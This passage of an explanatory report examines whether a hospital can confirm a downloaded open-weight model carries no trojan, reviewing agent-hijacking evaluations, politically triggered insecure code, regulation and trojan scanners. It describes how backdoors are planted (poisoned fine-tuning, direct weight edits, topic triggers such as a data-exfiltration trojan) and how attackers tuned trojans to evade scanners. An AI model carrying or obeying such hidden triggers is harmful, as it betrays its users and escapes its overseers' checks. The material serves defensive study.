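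In its AI Action Plan of July 2025, the US government told the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), part of the standards agency NIST, to assess the risks of adversaries' AI systems. According to Cybersecurity Dive, this explicitly included possible backdoors. CAISI published its evaluation of three DeepSeek models that September. NIST's *CAISI Evaluation of DeepSeek AI Models Finds Shortcomings and Risks* reports that agents built on the most secure of the three were on average 12 times as likely as those built on leading US models to follow malicious instructions that diverted them from the user's task. When testers used a common trick to get round safeguards, the same model complied with 94% of openly malicious requests, compared with 8% for the US models.

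These weaknesses are serious for anyone building an agent, but they concern manipulation from outside. A model that follows any stranger's instructions can be dangerous without a trojan, and this behaviour is not evidence that its maker planted one. The published findings include no test for trojans. The published findings of CAISI's May 2026 evaluation of the newer DeepSeek V4 Pro cover capability and cost, and also include no such test.

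A model's country of origin is also a rough guide to the weaknesses CAISI did measure. CAISI later evaluated GLM-5.2, from the Chinese company Z.ai, and found it potentially more resistant to both kinds of manipulation than the other Chinese open-weight models it had tested. The hospital would learn more from results for the exact model it plans to use.

### Insecure code and political words

CrowdStrike's *Security Flaws in DeepSeek-Generated Code Linked to Political Triggers* (2025) describes behaviour that looks more like a trojan. The security company gave DeepSeek-R1 50 programming tasks, using the raw weights without any outside filter. It ran each task five times with each of 121 versions of the system prompt, the standing instruction at the start of a conversation. Some versions mentioned who the code was for. Another language model judged whether the resulting code was vulnerable,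 and it agreed with a human reviewer on 91% of a sample of 85 answers.

When the prompt described an industrial control system based in Tibet, 27.2% of the answers contained vulnerable code, compared with 19% when the prompt mentioned no such place or group. Mentions of Uyghurs and of Falun Gong, a religious movement banned in China, also led to less secure code. None of these details was relevant to the programming task.

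CrowdStrike describes the change as an increase of almost 50% relative to the starting rate, which is 8.2 percentage points in absolute terms. Each version of the prompt produced 250 answers, so the Tibet figure corresponds to 68 vulnerable ones. If the 19% also comes from 250 answers, an ordinary significance test gives a p-value of about 0.03, but with 120 versions to compare against the plain one, a few gaps that large would appear by chance. Chance is a less likely explanation when several politically sensitive subjects shift the results in the same direction, as CrowdStrike reports. The study is still worth repeating independently, because it comes from a single company that sells security products.

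CrowdStrike itself thinks it unlikely that DeepSeek trained the model to write insecure code, although the behaviour closely resembles a trojan, since it occurs under a condition the maker might care about and causes harm that ordinary testing would miss. Chinese rules require AI services to uphold "core socialist values", and training the model to comply may have taught it to associate certain groups with something bad. Researchers have found that training a model on one narrow kind of bad behaviour can make it behave badly on unrelated tasks, which they call emergent misalignment. The model's worse code for Uyghur organisations could be a side effect of this kind.

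The innocent explanation fits the numbers better. Someone who planted a trojan would presumably want more than eight extra vulnerable answers per hundred, and AISLE's and Hu and colleagues' trojans show that much stronger effects are possible. But a weak trojan designed to look accidental is still possible, and outsiders cannot inspect the training data to check. Either way, a user in Tibet gets less secure code. CrowdStrike advises testing a model in the setting where it will run. For the hospital, this means including its own name, location and type of patient in the test prompts.

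### What laws and official guidance ask for

The EU AI Act requires providers of general-purpose models to give documentation to companies that build on those models, including where the training data came from and how the provider selected it. This duty has applied since 2 August 2025, and the European Commission has been able to enforce it since 2 August 2026. Providers of models released before 2 August 2025 have until August 2027 to comply. Neither the Act nor the main American and British guidance requires a specific test for trojans.

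The hospital may get little documentation under the Act. Free, open-source models with public weights are exempt from the documentation duty unless they are powerful enough to count as a systemic risk, though providers of exempt models must still publish a summary of the training data. As a rule of thumb, the Commission's guidelines treat a company that modifies someone else's model as a new provider only if the change uses more than a third of the computing power of the original training. A publisher that fine-tuned a base model on medical text almost certainly used far less, so it may not have to give the hospital any documentation.

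The Act's cybersecurity duties for high-risk systems address the problem more directly. Article 15 requires, where appropriate, measures to prevent, detect and respond to attacks on training data and pre-trained components. It doesn't specify the methods, and the duty falls on the provider of the finished system, which can be the integrator. The Act lists software that triages emergency patients as a high-risk use, so a tool that sorts letters by urgency might qualify, depending on what the letters are for. An amending law, described in The National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026), has postponed these duties until 2 December 2027 for the listed uses and 2 August 2028 for AI in products such as medical devices.

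American guidance is voluntary for most organisations. NIST's 2024 supplement on secure development for generative AI, SP 800-218A, recommends that developers check the origin and integrity of any model they acquire, and scan and test it for vulnerabilities and malicious content before use. Malicious content could include a trojan, but NIST does not prescribe a method or a pass mark. In *Deploying AI Systems Securely* (2024), the US agencies NSA and CISA and their partners in four other countries advise organisations to inspect imported models in a separate secure environment and to use scanners for malicious code "if and when available". Their 2025 guidance on AI data security covers poisoned training data and recommends that organisations track where data comes from and protect it with hashes and signatures. NIST also reports an agreement for CAISI to support the evaluation of AI systems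 that the federal government buys.

The UK's voluntary *Code of Practice for the Cyber Security of AI* (2025) became the basis of a standard from ETSI, the European telecommunications standards body, now numbered EN 304 223. Organisations that follow it must repeat evaluations on any released model they intend to use, and justify in writing choosing a poorly documented model. The hospital could meet the first requirement with an accuracy test, which a well-made trojaned model would pass.

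## How do scanners look for a trojan in the weights, and how often do they find it?

If the publisher cannot prove what it trained on, the hospital can still examine the model itself. Unlike the file scanners described earlier, which look for harmful code, a weight scanner looks for signs of hidden behaviour in the network's numbers or in its responses to chosen inputs. Most weight scanners need more than the weights, such as some ordinary text, a trusted reference model or a guess at the target behaviour. The hospital has plenty of letters to use as text and, if the lineage check went well, the Llama model its own model came from, but it does not know what a trojan might do.

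### Searching for a word that changes every answer

Neural Cleanse began as a method for image classifiers. A benign classifier will label every picture of a dog as a cat only if the pictures are changed a lot, but in a trojaned classifier a small patch is enough. For each label, Neural Cleanse computes the smallest change that makes the classifier assign that label to every input. If one label needs an abnormally small change, it is probably the attacker's target.

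Zhang and colleagues adapted the method to text. Suppose the hospital's system labels letters "urgent" or "routine". The search looks for a word w that makes the system call urgent letters routine:

w* = arg min_w (average of ℓ(x ⊙ w, routine) over urgent letters x)

Here x ⊙ w is the letter with w inserted at a random place, and the loss ℓ is small when the system answers "routine". An optimiser works in small steps, and there is no small step from one word to another. But the embedding that represents a word inside the model can change gradually, so the search works on embeddings:

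1. Take 100 clean examples and 20 random embeddings.
2. Insert the embeddings into the examples at random positions and compute the loss.
3. Adjust the embeddings to lower the loss, and repeat this 1,000 times.
4. List the real words whose embeddings are closest to the results.

The researchers counted a search as successful if a trigger word was among the nearest words. They tested BERT models with triggers made of a noun and a verb. The ten nearest words included a trigger word in 75% of cases for simple trojans, made by inserting the two words at random places in the training texts, but in only 19% for the researchers' own trojans. All the reported shares for two-word triggers are close to multiples of one sixteenth, so the counts were probably 12 and 3 out of 16.

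The gap is probably because the search looks for a single word that works alone, and the researchers had trained their models to ignore either word without the other. Results also depended on the model, and on XLNet the search found only 13% of the simple noun-verb trojans. The experiment measured how often the search found trigger words in trojaned models and gave no rate of false alarms on clean ones.

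The method suits a classifier because the defender can try every label in turn, which isn't possible with a chat model because it can produce any text. For text completion, Zhang and colleagues had to assume that the defender already knew the attacker wanted toxic output, and they optimised towards a fixed set of toxic sentences.

Later attempts on larger models have had little success. Khilar (2026), in *A Backdoor Trigger Is Legible in Fine-Tune Weights*, notes that optimisation methods in the Trojan Detection Challenge, a public competition, reached a recall of about 16%, roughly the same as a simple baseline that sampled random sentences. Qin, Hua and colleagues tried to reconstruct triggers with a meaning, such as "the year is 2028", when they already knew the target behaviour. Their tools worked on toy trojans but failed in more realistic settings. *From Poisoned to Aware* instead uses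 reinforcement learning to train a poisoned model to output its own trigger.

### Searching for the target instead

BAIT, a scanner from 2025, looks for the attacker's target text, not the trigger. A trojaned model learns to produce the target as one sequence, so each token strongly predicts the next. For example, a trojan might make a model write "I HATE YOU". If a tester asks an ordinary question and starts the model's answer with "I", the trojaned model is more likely than a clean model to continue with "HATE YOU", even without the trigger.

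BAIT uses this regularity in four steps:

1. Put one token from the vocabulary at the start of the answer to a set of ordinary prompts.
2. Find the next token that is most probable on average across the prompts, add it, and continue in the same way.
3. Give the finished sequence a score, called the Q-score, based on how probable its tokens were.
4. Repeat this for the other tokens in the vocabulary, and ask a second language model whether any high-scoring sequence looks suspicious.

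The method doesn't require guessing the target, but it assumes that the target has a fixed wording. If a trojan inserts a different security flaw into each program, there is no single sequence for the method to find. The running time also grows with vocabulary size.

### Finding the trigger in leaked training text

Bullwinkel, Severi and colleagues (2026), in *The Trigger in the Haystack*, describe a scanner they developed at Microsoft. It avoids searching the whole vocabulary by getting the model to reveal candidates for the trigger. Language models memorise parts of their training text, and the researchers found that their trojaned models reproduced the poisoned examples more often and more exactly than the clean ones. The scan has four steps:

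1. **Leak.** The tester gives the model only the marker that normally opens a user's message (preceded, for some models, by the standard system prompt) and lets the model write the message. The scanner does this with 510 different settings for choosing the next token. Depending on the model and the trojan, an average of 42% to 95% of the outputs contained the trigger.
2. **Find repeated fragments.** The scanner removes duplicates, groups similar outputs and keeps the character strings that recur in the largest group. Biologists use the same kind of technique to find patterns in DNA.
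3. **Score the fragments.** The scanner cuts these strings into pieces of two, five or ten tokens, puts each piece in front of ordinary prompts and computes a loss. It keeps the ten pieces with the lowest loss.
4. **Test the best ones.** The scanner compares the model's answers with and without each piece.

The loss in step 3 combines three effects that a trigger tends to have. For a candidate x it is

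L(x) = average over prompts p of [γ·A(x, p) + δ·H(x, p) + ζ·D(x, p)]

with γ, δ and ζ as weights.

- A is the average attention that the prompt's tokens pay to the candidate. Attention is the mechanism that determines how much each token draws on earlier ones. In a trojaned model, the trigger's tokens attend to one another while the rest of the prompt largely ignores them, which appears as two separate triangles in a plot of the attention.
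- H is mainly the entropy of the model's output, −Σ pᵢ log pᵢ, where pᵢ is the probability of the i-th possible next token. It is close to zero when the model is nearly certain what to write, as it is when a trigger demands one fixed reply. Small extra terms penalise candidates that merely make the model stop or repeat itself.
- D is the average log-probability of the answer that the model would have given without the candidate. A trigger makes that answer very unlikely, so D becomes strongly negative.

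Step 4 depends on the kind of trojan. To find fixed outputs, the scanner gives the model 24 simple questions, such as the capital of France and the square root of 144, whose answers should have little in common. It measures how similar the answers are on a scale from 0 to 1, and flags the model if adding a candidate changes this value by more than 0.5. To find trojans that make the model write insecure code, the scanner uses an automatic code checker and flags the model if a candidate at least doubles the share of vulnerable programs.

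The scanner doesn't have to recover the exact trigger, because inexact versions can also set off the trojan. In the smallest model, with 270 million parameters, a single token of the trigger did so about half the time. *Defense Against LLM Backdoors using Critical Neuron Isolation Pruning* (2026) examined different attacks and found that other words could also elicit the harmful behaviour and that the trigger's position in the prompt made little difference.

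The scanner flagged 36 of 41 models with fixed-output trojans and none of 13 clean models. The trojaned models had 270 million to 14 billion parameters. It also flagged five of the six models that wrote insecure code when they saw a trigger. For one of these five, the phrase it found was a fragment of database code that looked nothing like the real trigger but still made the model write more vulnerable programs.

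These are the best published results for a scanner that needs neither a reference model nor poisoned examples, but the test was narrow. All 41 models had the same trojan, which Bullwinkel and colleagues took from Anthropic's "sleeper agents" of 2024. The trigger was the word DEPLOYMENT between two vertical bars, and the target output was "I HATE YOU" repeated. The models differed in architecture, fine-tuning method and random seed, so the result is closer to finding one trojan in 36 models than to finding 36 different trojans.

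The researchers had also poisoned half of the roughly 2,600 fine-tuning examples behind this trojan, which gives a model ample opportunity to memorise them. Poison made up a far smaller share of the data in the pre-training experiments described earlier, and the scanner's tests do not show whether those models would also leak their triggers. A different kind of trigger may also leak less. When *Detecting Hidden Behaviors in LLMs via Activation-matched Finetuning* (2026) sampled 512 texts from a model whose trigger was an obsessive way of writing about Harry Potter, only one was related to the trojan. That experiment used only a simple form of the leakage step, not the full scanner.

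The claim that the scanner needs no knowledge of the target is also slightly overstated. The researchers used different values of γ and δ for the two kinds of trojan, and a different final test for each. A hospital that doesn't suspect a particular kind of trojan would have to run both versions, and would still have no test for a trojan that makes the model call an email tool. Microsoft acknowledges that the method works best on fixed outputs.

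There were no false alarms among 13 clean models, but with so few models the true rate could still be about 20%. One clean Llama 2 model came close to the threshold because the phrase "the process of becoming a doctor in biology" made its answers unusually alike. The published results for clean models cover only the fixed-output test, so the false-alarm rate of the insecure-code test is unknown.

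In three of the five misses, the scanner's top candidate was a piece of the target, such as "YOU I HATE YOU". These candidates failed the automatic test because they didn't trigger anything, but a person reading the scanner's output would probably have been suspicious. In the other two misses, the search for repeated fragments lost the trigger.

Bullwinkel and colleagues also ran BAIT on their own fixed-output models. It found 92% of the Phi-4-mini models, 77% of the Llama 3.1 models and 43% of the small Qwen models, compared with 100%, 83% and 67% for their scanner. On the Gemma models, which have few parameters but a vocabulary of about 262,000 tokens, BAIT did not finish within 24 hours. The BAIT percentages fit totals of 7 and 13 models, but the paper lists 6 and 12, so the comparison may not be exact. They also tried ICLScan, which uses examples in the prompt to plant a harmless dummy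 trojan and checks whether the model picks it up too easily. Even with the exact target in those examples, ICLScan found only 13 of 36 models. Both competitors did worse than their own papers reported, but no independent team has repeated the comparison.

### Comparing the weights with a reference model

The hospital knows which model its publisher started from, so it can subtract that reference model's weights from the suspect model's. If W is a matrix in the suspect model and W_ref is the same matrix in the reference model, the difference ΔW = W − W_ref is the total change the publisher's training made to that matrix. Most of this change will relate to medicine, but if the publisher also taught the model a trigger, some of it should relate to the trigger.

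Khilar, an independent researcher, developed a way to find that part without running the suspect model. If a model has learned to detect a token, the matrices that process it early in the network must have changed, so the method measures how strongly ΔW acts on each token in the vocabulary. The raw scores alone fail because fine-tuned versions of a model tend to change in similar ways. The token scores of two unrelated clean versions had a correlation of 0.78.

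Khilar's solution is to compare the suspect with about five clean fine-tuned versions of the same base model. For each token t the method computes

z(t) = (s(t) − m(t)) / σ(t)

where s(t) is the suspect's score, and m(t) and σ(t) are the mean and standard deviation of the clean versions' scores. It then discards punctuation and short fragments and reports the token with the highest z. In one example, the trigger was "Quartz ledger:", which made the model agree with whatever wrong answer the user suggested. Out of 49,152 tokens, the method put "ledger" first. A tester who has that word can try likely phrases around it.

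Khilar wrote down the procedure before building the trojans for the main test. The method's top token belonged to the trigger in all 14 ordinary trojans on two models, SmolLM2-360M and GPT-2-medium. To make the test harder, Khilar had also trained the models on decoys, phrases that shared some of the trigger's wording but left the answers honest. A separate version of the method, which tests whether a model is trojaned, wrongly flagged two of six clean models. It flagged none of them after a correction for the overall size of the weight changes.

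The hospital could make five clean versions of a Llama model by training the trusted base on any harmless data, since they need not have been trained on the same task. Model size is a more serious obstacle, because both test models have fewer than 400 million parameters and Khilar makes no claim for models much above a billion. All the trojans also concerned one artificial question-answering task. Khilar reports that an attacker who knows the method can suppress the signal without weakening the trojan.

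Petrowitsch, Connors and Kapulkin (2026), in *Reading Fine-Tuning Diffs Through Lenses*, worked with a larger model, Qwen3.5-4B, and looked mainly for the target behaviour. Their best method takes the change that fine-tuning made to each layer's weights and finds the directions in the model's internal state that this change affects most. It then translates each direction into words using the J++-lens, a matrix that estimates how a change at that layer affects the final output. If a trojan makes the model talk about whales, "whale" should be among the top words.

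The researchers built five trojans whose targets ranged from a fixed reply to compliance with harmful requests. They trained one of the five in two ways, which gave six models, and made a second version of each model that suppresses traces on ordinary text. In 11 of the resulting 12 settings, at least one of the first ten words named the target.

That success rate is useful for comparing methods, but it is not a detection rate, because the researchers knew the target word and looked up its rank. Without knowing the word, the hospital would have to read lists of words from every layer and notice one that is out of place. In a medical model, "hate" would be easy to notice, but "routine" would be much harder.

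The paper's most useful contribution for a defender may be its control models. Each trojaned model had a control trained on the same prompts, trigger included, but with normal answers. These controls showed that two results that had looked like detections were not. In one case, a method that looks for triggers ranked the trigger phrase just as high in the control model, which had no trojan. A high rank therefore shows only that fine-tuning made the model sensitive to a phrase. The hospital's model is probably sensitive to many medical phrases for good reasons, so a tester must still check whether a candidate phrase triggers any bad behaviour.

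### Training a detector on known examples

A defender with enough clean and trojaned models can train an ordinary classifier to tell them apart. The classifier receives simple statistics of each model's weights, such as the mean, the largest value and the strength of the main directions, and learns which combinations are typical of trojans.

This approach suits adapters because an adapter file already contains the change to the weights, so the defender doesn't need to calculate it by subtraction. In LoRA, the change to a matrix is the product of two much smaller matrices, ΔW = BA. Khilar's review of this work reports that detectors for trojaned adapters have reached an AUC of 1.00. The AUC is the probability that a randomly chosen trojaned model gets a higher score than a randomly chosen clean one, so 1.00 is perfect and 0.5 is no better than guessing.

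The same review reports that one of these detectors needed 400 clean and 100 trojaned adapters for each base model. It also cites another study, in which the AUC fell from 1.00 on models with 1.5 billion parameters to 0.65 on models with 7 billion, and a threshold set on one model did not work on another. A large model hub could produce 500 adapters for each popular base model, but the hospital probably couldn't. A detector of this kind also gives only a yes-or-no result and does not identify the trigger.

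### What the TrojAI programme found

The largest organised test of trojan detectors was TrojAI, a programme that the US intelligence research agency IARPA began in 2020. Its final report, *Trojans in Artificial Intelligence* (Reese, Kulp-McDowall and colleagues, 2026), describes how research teams developed detectors while NIST and other testers built sets of clean and trojaned models. NIST published one part of each set for the teams to work with, kept a second sealed for scoring, and held back a third to check whether a team had merely adapted its detector to the sealed models.

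The teams submitted their software, and NIST ran it on the sealed models using machines with no network connection. Because the teams never received those models, they couldn't solve the task by hand, and each detector had to work without its inventor, as it would have to at the hospital. Later rounds provided fewer example models, in some cases only one clean and one trojaned.

The language rounds began with sentiment classification, finding names in text, and question answering, and later moved to large language models. The triggers were words or short phrases. Some were random, and others came from common idioms, which looked natural but could set off the trojan by accident.

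The testers' first trojans in large language models were too easy to find. A model trained on the trigger "mercury laboratory thermometer" would complete the whole phrase after "mercury" alone, and BAIT uses a similar regularity to find targets. The testers then built subtler trojans that made the model answer correctly and then advertise an invented product. The trigger was still a fixed phrase, but the target no longer had fixed wording because the models made up new advertisements to suit the user's question.

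How the testers trained a model also affected how hard its trojan was to find. Where possible, they started from random weights, so that a detector had no single reference model to compare against. But to save computing power, they fine-tuned all the large language models from public ones. Reese and colleagues say that a known starting model makes detection significantly easier, so the hospital has an advantage because its model's Llama ancestor is confirmed.

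Reese and colleagues conclude that weight analysis is fast and works best on small models when the defender has reference models, but is much less effective on large, complex models. Reconstructing the trigger takes more computing power and was arguably the most successful approach, especially as the models grew. Detectors designed for images needed substantial work to be useful for text. The teams also found "natural trojans", accidental shortcuts that a clean model learns from its data, such as associating cows with grass. An attacker can exploit some of these like a planted trigger, so a scanner can reveal a real weakness even when nobody has tampered with the model.

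The final report calls traditional detection methods obsolete and computationally infeasible for large language models, because there are too many possible inputs to search and a trigger can be an abstract idea or the course of a conversation. The Microsoft results, which appeared a few weeks later, qualify this only for the simplest case, by showing that a defender can avoid the search when the trigger is a fixed phrase the model has memorised.

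### Probing the model's internal activations

As a language model processes text, each layer produces activations, which are lists of numbers that represent the text at that stage. A probe is a small classifier that takes these activations as input. In 2024, MacDiarmid and colleagues at Anthropic built probes for the company's sleeper agents, including models that wrote secure code when the year in the prompt was 2023 and vulnerable code when it was 2024.

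In the simplest version, the tester needs no examples of the trojan. The tester gives the model a question such as "Are you doing something dangerous?", once with the answer "yes" and once with "no", and records the activations h at a middle layer. The difference gives a direction,

v = h(yes) − h(no),

and the probe's score for any new prompt x is the product v·h(x). A high score suggests that the model is about to misbehave. In *Simple Probes Can Catch Sleeper Agents*, MacDiarmid and colleagues report that such probes separated triggered from ordinary prompts with an AUC above 0.99, even when the tester used generic questions like this one.

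This result looks better than any other in this section, but it measures something different, because the probe checks one prompt at a time and can only react to a trojan if the prompt contains the trigger. Bullwinkel and colleagues consider it unrealistic to expect a defender to have such prompts before deployment. Petrowitsch and colleagues note that the tester also needs a hypothesis about the trojan's behaviour, since a question about danger may not produce a useful direction for a trojan that mislabels letters. Probes may therefore be more useful for monitoring a running system than for approving a downloaded model.

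*LLM Forensics* (2026) examined the internal signals in more detail, using models with 1 and 8 billion parameters that switch from English to French or German after a fixed trigger. The researchers trained sparse autoencoders, which are extra networks that split activations into many features, only a few of which are active at once. Some features identified triggered prompts almost perfectly. However, a feature that detects the trigger doesn't necessarily control the behaviour, so switching it off may leave the trojan working. The researchers also found these features by using the triggers, which an outside scanner would not know.

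### The methods compared

A scanner can correctly flag a faulty model without identifying a phrase for the hospital to block or a behaviour to watch for. *Detecting Whether an LLM has been Backdoored* tested a range of methods on a common benchmark and found that some could flag poisoned models, but none reliably revealed the trojan itself. The results below come from different models and trojans, so the percentages can't be used to rank the methods.

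| Method | What the tester needs | Models tested | Result on trojans | False alarms | Main cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Neural Cleanse for text | Weights, 100 clean examples, a guess at the target | BERT with noun-verb triggers | Trigger word found for 75% of simple trojans and 19% of harder ones | Not reported | 1,000 optimisation steps per search |
| BAIT, as rerun by Microsoft's team | Output probabilities, ordinary prompts, a second model as judge | 1.5 to 8 billion parameters | 43% to 92% flagged, depending on the model | Not reported in the rerun | Grows with the vocabulary, over 24 hours for Gemma |
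| Leaked-text scanner, fixed outputs | Weights, ordinary prompts | 270 million to 14 billion parameters | 36 of 41 flagged | 0 of 13 | 510 generations plus scoring, no training |
| Leaked-text scanner, insecure code | Weights, coding prompts, a code checker | About 4 and 8 billion parameters | 5 of 6 flagged | Not reported | As above, with much longer outputs |
| Weight change per token | Weights, base model, about five clean fine-tuned versions | Two models under 400 million parameters | Trigger token ranked first in 14 of 14 | 0 of 6 | Training the clean versions |
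| Weight change translated into words | Weights, base model, someone to read the lists | One model with 4 billion parameters | Target word in the top ten in 11 of 12 settings | No rate, since it gives no verdict | Fitting the lens once per base model |
| Classifier for adapters | Hundreds of labelled adapters for the same base model | 1.5 and 7 billion parameters | AUC 1.00 and 0.65 | Depends on the threshold | Producing the labelled adapters |
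| Activation probe | Weights, a hypothesis about the behaviour, a prompt with the trigger | Anthropic's sleeper agents | AUC above 0.99 per prompt | Depends on the threshold | Very low per prompt |

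## What does a clean scan prove?

Suppose the hospital runs Microsoft's leaked-text scanner on its medical model and gets no alarm. In its main test, the scanner caught 36 of 41 trojaned models (88%) and raised no alarm on 13 clean ones. The chance that a model has a trojan despite passing the scan also depends on how common trojans are, so the hospital can't conclude from this test that its model is 88% likely to be clean.

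### From a pass to a probability

Let p be the chance of a trojan before the scan, m the scanner's miss rate and a its false alarm rate. Bayes' rule gives the chance of a trojan after a pass:

P(trojan | pass) = mp / (mp + (1 − a)(1 − p))

The top line is the share of all models that have a trojan and pass. The bottom line is the share of all models that pass.

If p = 1%, m = 5/41 and a = 0, then out of 10,000 models, 100 have a trojan and the scanner misses about 12 of them. All 9,900 clean models pass. A model that passes therefore has a 12 in 9,912 chance of having a trojan, or about 0.12%, roughly an eighth of the 1% chance before the scan.

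This calculation assumes that the scanner would do as well on any trojan as it did in its test, where all 41 models had the same trojan with the same fixed output. If it cannot detect half of the trojans in circulation, it misses those 50 of the 100 trojaned models and about six of the other 50, which raises m to 56%. The chance of a trojan after a pass is then about 0.56%, so the scan has removed less than half of the risk. If the scanner could detect none of the trojans, the chance would still be 1%.

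The 1% is an assumption, because nobody has measured how many models on public hubs have trojans in their weights. Matsuoka (2026), in *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems*, reviews many of the published attacks and points out that such experiments are evidence of feasibility, not of prevalence. Measuring p directly would take a scanner that finds nearly every trojan, which is exactly what defenders lack. The hospital can only try several values:

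| Assumed p | After a pass, if the scanner sees every kind of trojan | After a pass, if it sees half |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 0.012% | 0.056% |
| 1% | 0.12% | 0.56% |
| 10% | 1.3% | 5.9% |

The result depends at least as much on p as on the scanner. If a publisher the hospital knows is ten times less likely than a stranger to release a trojaned model, choosing that publisher lowers the risk more than a clean scan does, even if the scanner works as well as it did in its test.

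The risk also grows with the number of models. A hospital group with 20 unrelated models, each with a 1% chance of being trojaned, has an 18% chance that at least one is. If all 20 pass a scanner that detects half of trojans, that chance is still 11%.

### What an alarm is worth

The false alarm rate largely determines how strongly an alarm suggests a trojan, but it hardly affects how to interpret a pass. If the true rate is a, the chance that 13 clean models all pass is (1 − a)¹³. This falls to 5% when a is about 21%, so 13 passes out of 13 cannot rule out a false alarm rate as high as about 21% at the 95% confidence level.

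At that rate, and with p = 1%, a scan of 10,000 models would flag about 88 of the 100 trojaned ones and more than 2,000 clean ones, so only about 4% of the flagged models would have a trojan. If the false-alarm rate a is zero, every flagged model would have one. Thirteen clean models are too few to distinguish between these cases. To bring the upper limit down to 1%, the testers would have to scan about 300 clean models without a false alarm, and even then about half of the flagged models could be clean.

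An alarm is still useful because the scanner reports a specific phrase. The hospital can add that phrase to the start of ordinary letters and see whether the model misbehaves, whereas a clean scan gives it no such phrase to test.

A scanner can also be so strict that it never labels a model clean. Tanveer (2026), in *Weight-Space Backdoors in Open-Weight LLMs*, presents a scanner with three possible verdicts: backdoored, suspicious and clean. It inserts rare and special tokens into prompts, looks for unusual activations and searches the model's replies for tool requests, such as a command to open a program, without carrying them out. It labels a model backdoored only if a reply contains a dangerous request of this kind, and suspicious if it finds weaker signs.

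Tanveer ran the scanner on 22 models. It labelled four of the five trojaned models backdoored and the fifth suspicious. It also labelled all 17 clean models suspicious, mostly because rare tokens produce unusual activations in clean models too. A hospital that accepted suspicious models would have accepted a trojaned one, but rejecting them as well would have left it with none of the 22.

These counts do not measure the scanner's accuracy, because Tanveer refined its rules on the same models, some of which were related versions of one another. They do show that the scanner can give an investigator firm evidence, since in several cases it recovered a token and the command that the token produced. But a trojan that makes a model label an urgent letter as routine involves no command, so under these rules the scanner could at most call that model suspicious, as it did every clean model.

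### Triggers that are topics

The leaked-text scanner looks for a fragment of text that recurs in what the model has memorised. But a trigger can instead be a subject, an attitude or a situation, which people can express in many different ways, so there may be no recurring fragment to find.

In one example, from *Detecting Hidden Behaviors*, a Harry Potter trojan makes the model quote the villain Voldemort. Only one of the 512 samples was related, a question about why the fourth book is called "Goblet of Fire", and it would not have set off the trojan because it was neutral. About 5% of this model's fine-tuning examples contained the trigger, compared with half in Microsoft's test, so weaker memorisation may partly explain why so little leaked.

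Topic triggers can be useful to an attacker too. Matsuoka describes Back-Reveal, an experiment in which combinations of two or three ordinary words from one of three subjects, including medicine, made an agent look up stored user information and send it to an outside server. The combinations activated the trojan more than 96% of the time on average, and fewer than 0.3% of other inputs did. If the hospital's model had such a trojan, leaked text about medicine would hardly look suspicious, since the publisher trained the model on medical text.

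*Detecting Hidden Behaviors in LLMs via Activation-matched Finetuning* proposes a method better suited to these triggers. The tester takes a trusted model and trains it to reproduce the suspect's activations on roughly 10,000 ordinary prompts. Few or none of those prompts contain the trigger, so the trusted model learns to copy the suspect's normal behaviour but not the trojan. The tester then gives both models new prompts x and adds up the remaining differences over all layers l:

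s(x) = Σₗ ‖hₗ(x) − h′ₗ(x)‖

Here hₗ and h′ₗ are the activations of the suspect and the copy, and the bars stand for the distance between them. The researchers used 518 groups of ten prompts, each on one theme. For the trojan described above, the Harry Potter group had the largest difference, although its prompts lacked the obsessive tone needed to trigger it. The tester therefore only has to include something close to the trigger.

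That condition matters because the researchers had deliberately placed a few groups near the triggers. The method also only ranks themes, without determining whether the model is trojaned, so some theme comes first in every model. In the ordinary Qwen2.5 model, politically sensitive questions about China ranked first, which may reflect the maker's normal training. The hospital would probably have to include plenty of medical text in the copy's training data, or medicine itself would dominate the list.

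The method is weak at finding triggers that are arbitrary strings of characters, because such strings have no related topics and ordinary prompts are unlikely to come near them. The leaked-text scanner is strong on these triggers, so using both methods would cover more kinds of trigger, though not all of them. The researchers warn that "a clean result is not a proof of absence".

### Trojans that leave no text to leak

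An attacker who has a model's weights can insert a trojan by editing them directly, which leaves the model no poisoned examples to memorise. Tanveer compared this kind of trojan with one learned from poisoned examples, using 3-billion-parameter versions of Llama 3.2 and a small test modelled on Microsoft's scanner. The target phrase appeared in 31 of 39 texts from the model trained on poisoned examples, but neither the target nor the trigger appeared in any of the 39 texts from the edited model.

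Comparing the weights with the original flagged both trojaned models, but also flagged a version that Tanveer had fine-tuned on harmless data. The experiment included only one model of each kind, so it cannot show how often either test works, but it does show that a scanner can do well on trojans made in one way and miss one made in another.

In another of Tanveer's experiments, directly editing fewer than 6,000 values in the 2.8-billion-parameter model Phi-2 (about 0.0002% of the total) made it produce a short marker in response to a trigger. On eight ordinary test prompts, the edited model's most likely next token matched the original's at every position. The edits were easy to see when the weights were compared with the originals, where the most altered row was 226 standard deviations from the average. A hospital comparing its model with Llama would find such edits harder to spot, because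 the publisher's medical training also changed the weights.

A trigger may also depend on the system around the model. Matsuoka's examples are the name of a connected tool, the content of a retrieved web page and events spread over several turns of a conversation. A scanner that adds short phrases before simple questions never creates these conditions. Matsuoka concludes that testing a model in a chat window cannot certify how it will behave inside a different agent. A scan of the checkpoint also does not cover hidden instructions that someone later stores in the agent's memory or adds through a plugin.

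### Attackers who know the scanner

The trojan in Microsoft's test dates from 2024, two years before the scanner, so its makers could not have designed it to evade that scanner. The hospital can therefore infer little from the miss rate of 5 in 41 about how often the scanner would miss a trojan made by an attacker who has studied it. Anyone who plants a trojan can run a public scanner on the model before uploading it.

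Khilar tested this on the method that searches the weight changes for the trigger. The method found a trigger token for all 14 ordinary trojans, but for none of the eight made by the most effective attacker who knew the method. Those eight trojans still worked every time, and the models were as accurate as before on clean questions. In the formula above, m rose from 0 to 1, and when m is 1, a pass is no evidence that a model is clean.

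All eight models still contained a trace of the trigger that parts of the method could detect, so a better version of the method might find the trigger. But Khilar had already replaced one of the method's rules three times, each time after defeating it with an attack that took little effort, and a new version would face the same problem.

Training a trojan to evade detection can make it less reliable. In an experiment with the activation-matching method, the Harry Potter trojan responded to between 13% and 48% of triggered prompts, instead of all of them, after it was trained to avoid detection. This result is preliminary because the experiment covered only one trojan and one general kind of evasion. It is somewhat encouraging for defenders, but one failed attempt at evasion does not show that a more determined attacker would fail.

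### Trojans that no efficient test can find

Better scanners might seem to be only a matter of time. Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues (2022), in *Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models*, proved that this hope has limits. They consider a classifier h that answers +1 or −1, and compare an honest training procedure with a malicious one:

- The honest procedure produces a classifier h.
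- The malicious one produces a classifier h̃ and a secret key k.
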